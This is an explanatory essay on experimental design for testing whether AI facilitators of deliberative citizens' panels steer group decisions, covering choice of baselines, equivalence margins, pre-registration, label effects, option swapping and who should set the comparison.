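In a trial of AI facilitation, panels with no facilitator can serve as the placebo arm. When AI and human facilitators produce similar outcomes, these panels show whether the human facilitators moved their groups or hardly affected them. The Finnish Citizens' Parliament had no unmoderated arm, so the similar outcomes that Herne and Grönlund report for automated and human moderation could mean that both moved their groups or that neither had much effect.

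### When all four baselines agree

Suppose the AI's panels had averaged 64% instead of 56%. That would be 14 points above unaided panels, 7 above human-facilitated ones, 18 above the briefing and 10 above the framing pool, and higher than every individual framing in the pool. The organiser could then say that the AI moved panels towards buses by an estimated 7 points or more, whichever of the four baselines, or weighted mixture of them, people prefer.

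The claim that all four baselines agree depends on the smallest difference, +7 points. An interval of ±4.4 points around it excludes zero. With only four human facilitators and the more cautious ±7.4 points, the interval includes zero, and the claim would remain unproven.

Agreement between the signs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all four differences use the same AI average. If the AI panels happened to include more bus users, all four differences would rise together. If the AI had no effect and all five arms had the same true average, the AI arm would still come out highest one time in five and lowest one time in five, so all four signs would match 40% of the time. Four independent comparisons would match only 12.5% of the time. Each difference therefore needs its own test. An organiser who reports only the largest difference also needs to correct for multiple comparisons,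 but one who claims that all four are positive doesn't, because every test has to pass.

Agreement among the four baselines also can't show whether the shift was welcome or whether they all share a bias, such as one built into the city's choice to offer only buses and parks.

It is much harder to show by all four baselines that an AI does not steer. The averages here run from 46% for people who only read the briefing to 57% for human-facilitated panels. Even if an AI's panels averaged 51.5%, halfway between the two, they would be 5.5 points from each, so no AI could come within the 3-point margin of all four baselines. The human facilitators would fail the same test, since their panels are 7 points from the unaided ones and 11 from the people who only read the briefing. An organiser should require an AI to pass against every baseline only if the highest and lowest are no more than twice the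 margin apart. Otherwise, the organiser has to decide which baseline matters most.

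## Choosing a baseline, running the comparison and reporting it

When different baselines give different results, an organiser can usually choose between them by asking which decision the result has to inform. *Control intervention design for preclinical and clinical trials* (2023), a set of consensus recommendations from stroke research, similarly recommends choosing the comparison that addresses the specific research question. *Clinician's Guide to Evaluating and Developing eHealth Interventions for Mental Health* (2020) describes a disagreement over control groups so serious that the US National Institutes of Health formed an expert panel on how to choose them.

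| Decision | Baseline | Reason | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to add an AI where nobody facilitates | Groups with no AI | Shows what would happen otherwise | Low: participants' pay | Unaided groups have biases too, and members may use private chatbots |
| Whether to replace a person with an AI | Groups with human facilitators | Shows what the switch would change | High: many facilitators | The AI and the people may steer the same way |
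| Whether the AI departs from an agreed text | Groups that discuss from a fixed briefing | Both sides can check the text beforehand | Moderate: committee time | Any slant in the text becomes part of the baseline |
| Whether the AI favours one side among possible framings | Groups with a randomly drawn framing | No single wording has to count as neutral | Moderate: collecting framings and running extra groups | The result depends on who fills the pool |

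The human arm is by far the most expensive. Participants in the four-arm trial of GPT-4o earned a median of $14.40 an hour, so an hour with a panel of five would cost $72. A professional who charges $3,000 a day and runs eight panels in that day would add $375 to each. A human-facilitated panel would then cost about six times as much as an unaided one. An organiser who can pay for a human arm should also run unaided panels, since they add little to the total cost.

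### Running the comparison

1. Name the decision outcome. It should be a number for each group that shows which option gained, such as the share of the budget for buses. With three or more options, the plan should cover how groups' choices split among all of them.

2. Fix the baseline, the equivalence margin and the rules for dropping groups, and register them publicly before recruiting anyone. The margin should reflect what a shift would cost. On a budget of $10 million, 3 points means $300,000 moved from parks to buses. The rules for dropping groups matter more than they may seem to. Córdova and colleagues dropped 48 of 186 groups, mostly because a member never cast a final vote. They had registered their rules beforehand, but a researcher who wrote such rules after seeing the results could choose which quarter of the data to ignore.

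3. Specify the facilitator or the framing pool. For an AI, this means the exact model version, the prompt and the rule for when it speaks. For people, it means their training and instructions, and for a pool, every framing and its weight. Then freeze all of it. Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Deliberate Lab*, describe the open-source platform on which the charity trial ran. It logs calls to the model and exports the settings along with the transcripts. It also lets an experimenter edit the AI's prompt, replace a participant or move people between groups during a session. Those features are useful in a pilot, but using them in the trial itself could change the treatment or undo the random assignment.

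4. Assign whole groups, after they have formed. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, participants waited up to five minutes for a group of four or five to fill, and only then did the researchers draw its condition. If they had drawn the condition first, people might have waited longer for one arm than another, and the impatient ones would have left.

5. Keep duration and information equal. Alsobay and colleagues kept every group in the chat for the full ten minutes, whereas Córdova and colleagues set only a five-minute minimum. Equal time on the clock isn't always equal time to talk. If the chat freezes for 30 seconds in every three minutes while the AI posts, members get 12.5 minutes of discussion in a 15-minute session. An unaided arm needs the same pauses, or its members will have 20% more time.

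6. Publish every contrast, with its interval. Five arms give ten pairwise comparisons, and a reader may care about one that the researchers don't. Alsobay and colleagues went further and released all 14,343 messages from their trial, together with every request to GPT-4o and every response.

The report should also describe how the baseline was actually run, because this may differ from the plan. In the four-arm trial, for example, some human facilitators did much less than they were instructed to.

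### Who agrees to take part

Random assignment can fail before the discussion starts if people know which arm they are joining. In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 German adults. Each read descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts, with three randomly attributed to AI and three to people. When a person did the task, 47.4% of answers leaned towards taking part, compared with 40.0% when an AI did it. The share of answers expecting a good discussion was also lower with AI, at 47.5% compared with 56.9%.

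The gap was wider among people who saw large risks in AI, and narrower among those who saw benefits, used AI more often or thought of it in human terms. General attitudes to technology made no detectable difference. Participants only read descriptions and stated their intentions, so the gap in actual attendance could be larger or smaller.

If invitations name the facilitator, a difference in who joins can look like steering. Suppose that out of every hundred residents, 40 would join a panel with either kind of facilitator, and another 7 would join only if a person ran it. The 40 would give buses 54% on average, and the 7 would give them 40%. Even if no facilitator influenced anybody, the AI panels would average 54% and the human-facilitated ones 51.9%, so the AI would appear to steer towards buses by about 2 points.

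Organisers can avoid this problem by inviting everyone to a discussion that either a person or an AI may run, and assigning groups only after people have accepted. The estimate then applies only to people who would accept either facilitator. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch object to experiments that secure participation in advance because such experiments leave out people who would stay away from an AI. Organisers can measure how many people stay away separately, by randomly varying the invitation and counting who accepts.

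High ratings from people assigned to an arm don't show that they would have chosen it. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) makes this point about emotional support, where most earlier experiments assigned people to a human or an AI.

### Separating the words from the label

Even when the arms contain similar people, members who know that an AI is facilitating may react to that fact as well as to what it writes. *A novel provocation protocol to identify nocebo effects in clinical practice* describes a medical design for this kind of problem, the balanced placebo design. Some patients get a drug and others a placebo, and researchers tell half of each group that they got the drug and the other half that they got the placebo. The experiment can then estimate the effect of the drug, the effect of expecting it, and whether one changes the other.

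The same design works for facilitators. The table gives made-up shares for buses.

| | Members believe a person is facilitating | Members believe an AI is facilitating |
|---|---|---|
| A person facilitates | 57% | 53% |
| The AI facilitates | 60% | 56% |

The AI's messages move panels 3 points further towards buses than a person's do, whether members believe the facilitator is an AI or a person. Believing it is an AI moves panels 4 points towards parks, whoever is facilitating. A trial with honest labels would compare 57% with 56% and find a difference of −1 point, which hides both effects. The effect of the messages may also depend on the label. If a person posing as an AI had produced 55%, the AI's messages would have moved panels 3 points further than a person's under a human label, but only 1 point further under an AI label.

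*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports a similar result from a real experiment on feeling heard. People generally rated AI replies as more supportive than human ones, but felt less heard when they believed an AI had written to them. When the replies were accurately labeled, people rated the two sources equally.

Labels seem to affect how people rate a message more than whether it persuades them. In *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, participants read the same facilitator messages under an AI or a human label, and rated the "AI" lower on warmth and competence. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025) also found that satisfaction was 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale under the human label than under the AI one. By contrast, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce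 their persuasive effects* (2026) reports that policy messages were about equally persuasive whether they were attributed to an expert AI, a human expert or no one.

The evidence from live groups is less clear. The argument-adding bot raised the number of arguments per person by 0.23 standard deviations when labelled "Moderator" and by 0.15 when labelled "AI Moderator". The difference was not significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.20 to +0.04, so the AI label could have removed most of the bot's effect. The bot was an AI under every label, so this experiment fills only the bottom row of the table. None of these studies measured how a label affects a group's decision.

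Filling the whole table requires lying to people in two of the four arms, as *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* points out about the medical version. An experimenter can warn participants beforehand that some of what they read about the study may be false, and tell them the truth afterwards. The lie also has to be believable. A person who types nine words at a time will not pass for GPT-4o, so the human facilitators would probably need ready-made messages.

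Researchers can avoid lying to participants by not telling them whether the facilitator is a human or an AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) withheld this information in one-to-one conversations, and also disabled copying and pasting so that the human persuaders couldn't send AI-written text. Participants will still guess, so the exit survey should ask whether they thought a human or an AI was writing.

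A city that intends to tell residents about the AI needs only the two arms with true labels, because residents' reactions to the label will be part of what happens when the city uses the AI. A developer who wants to know why the arms differ also needs the two with false labels.

### Comparing one AI with another

Developers often compare a new facilitator with another AI, since both are cheap to run and can be identical except for one feature. *Consensus or Diversity?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI that looked for a viewpoint missing from the chat and argued for it. The AI drew these viewpoints from a survey of more than 12,000 Dutch people. The control was a conventional AI facilitator that summarised the discussion and looked for common ground. Both ran on DeepSeek-V4 and used the same collection of evidence. Each group discussed one climate policy with each AI.

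With the conventional AI facilitator, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. With the other AI facilitator, most groups moved towards the middle. The participants were 16 students from one master's course, and Xia and colleagues call the findings descriptive.

Like-minded groups often become more extreme without any facilitator, so the conventional facilitator may have failed to prevent this shift rather than caused it. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a no-AI arm, even with a much larger sample.

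Comparing two AIs also can't reveal a bias that they share. If the evidence given to both made the case for offshore wind better than the case against it, both could push groups towards wind farms, and the push would cancel out when one average was subtracted from the other. Using models from different companies helps only a little, because they learn from much of the same text.

The comparison is still a good way to choose between two prompts or two versions of a product. Neutral names help. Parisi and colleagues called their two strategies "Facilitator 1" and "Facilitator 2", so participants couldn't tell what each was meant to do. Adding groups with no AI makes the design much more informative. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) compared ordinary AI agents, agents with personas and no AI, all on the same interface. Those agents joined the discussion as participants, but the same three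 arms would suit facilitators.

### Swapping the options

An organiser can also compare AI-facilitated panels with each other, which requires no outside baseline. Half the panels see the options in one order and half in the reverse order. If the options have invented names, the organiser also swaps the names, so that each set of facts appears under each name equally often.

Suppose the AI panels give buses 58% when the question mentions buses first and 54% when it mentions parks first. The average is still 56%, and coming first puts buses 2 points above it. If buses got 56% in both orders, the order would have no effect. If whichever option came first got 56%, buses would get 56% when mentioned first and 44% when mentioned second, and the apparent lean towards buses would be entirely due to position.

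The four-arm trial couldn't separate the effects of names from the effects of information, because each city had the same facts in every group and each colour nickname came with the same set of information. If people or GPT-4o favoured Myloria for its name, that would have looked the same in the data as favouring it for its facts. Alsobay and colleagues acknowledge that the colours could have influenced both the participants and the model.

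Their published data would allow a simpler version of the check. Someone could swap "Eldoron" and "Myloria" throughout the saved requests, send both versions to a model several times, and see whether the replies differ in anything but the names. This would test the AI alone, whereas in live panels an order effect could come from the members, since people favour what comes first even without an AI.

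An AI can pass the check and still steer the group. If it favours buses themselves, it will favour them in either order, and the outcome will follow the option, just as it would after a fair discussion. The check also doesn't detect a facilitator that hurries groups towards agreement or always strengthens the majority. It works poorly with real names, because giving the Global Fund for Women's description to an animal charity would mean misleading participants, many of whom would notice.

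### Signs of a misleading report

- The researchers chose the baseline after seeing the results. In the large bus trial, a company could advertise the −1 from human facilitators and leave out the +6 from unaided panels. Comparing the report with the registered plan will usually expose this.
- An untrained person appears as "a facilitator". Hale and Gratch call their human mediators "novice" in the paper's summary, and Alsobay and colleagues call theirs "lay", but such a word easily drops out when a press release retells the result.
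- Satisfaction serves as evidence of neutrality. Participants in the charity trial preferred AI facilitators that had shifted money between charities.
- A small trial finds no difference, and the report treats this as proof that there is none. A report that gives no interval and no equivalence margin can't support a claim that the AI doesn't steer.

### Who should choose the baseline?

The developer knows the system best and may be paying for the trial, but has an interest in the result. Drug research shows the risk. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* (2022) reviewed 157 trials from three leading medical journals. Industry-funded trials had more statistically significant positive results, and more often compared the drug with a placebo or with nothing. This doesn't prove companies picked easy comparisons, since a new drug may have no established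 rival. But *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (2007) lists the choice of comparison drug among possible sources of bias.

An AI company that wants to show that its facilitator doesn't steer groups would have an incentive to choose a baseline that moves them in the same direction as its product. A very active human facilitator or another AI might do this. A drug company's incentive would differ, because a weak comparison makes a drug look effective.

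The strongest reason to let the organiser choose the baseline is that they know what the panels would do without the AI. But organisers sometimes want a particular answer, and practitioners have reported pressure from such clients. An organiser who likes the direction in which the AI steers the group has little reason to choose a baseline that would reveal it.

Participants have a good claim to choose the baseline because the panel's decision is theirs. The stroke recommendations also advise researchers to involve people with lived experience when they design a comparison. Residents might care about a baseline that experts would overlook, such as what the panel decided last year. However, people who have agreed to join an AI-facilitated panel are a poor sample of residents, because those who distrust AI are less likely to join.

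An independent body could require the same baseline for every product so that cities could compare products. It would also have no stake in buses or parks. But a national standard may not match what a particular city would otherwise do, and developers may tune their systems to a test that never changes.

The organiser should probably propose the baseline and give the reason in writing. Residents, including some who declined to join an AI-facilitated panel, could then ask for a second baseline. An independent body should register both baselines before recruitment starts and keep the data afterwards. If a small city has no such body, a university with no stake in the product could do this. The developer would supply a frozen version of the system and have no say in choosing the baselines.
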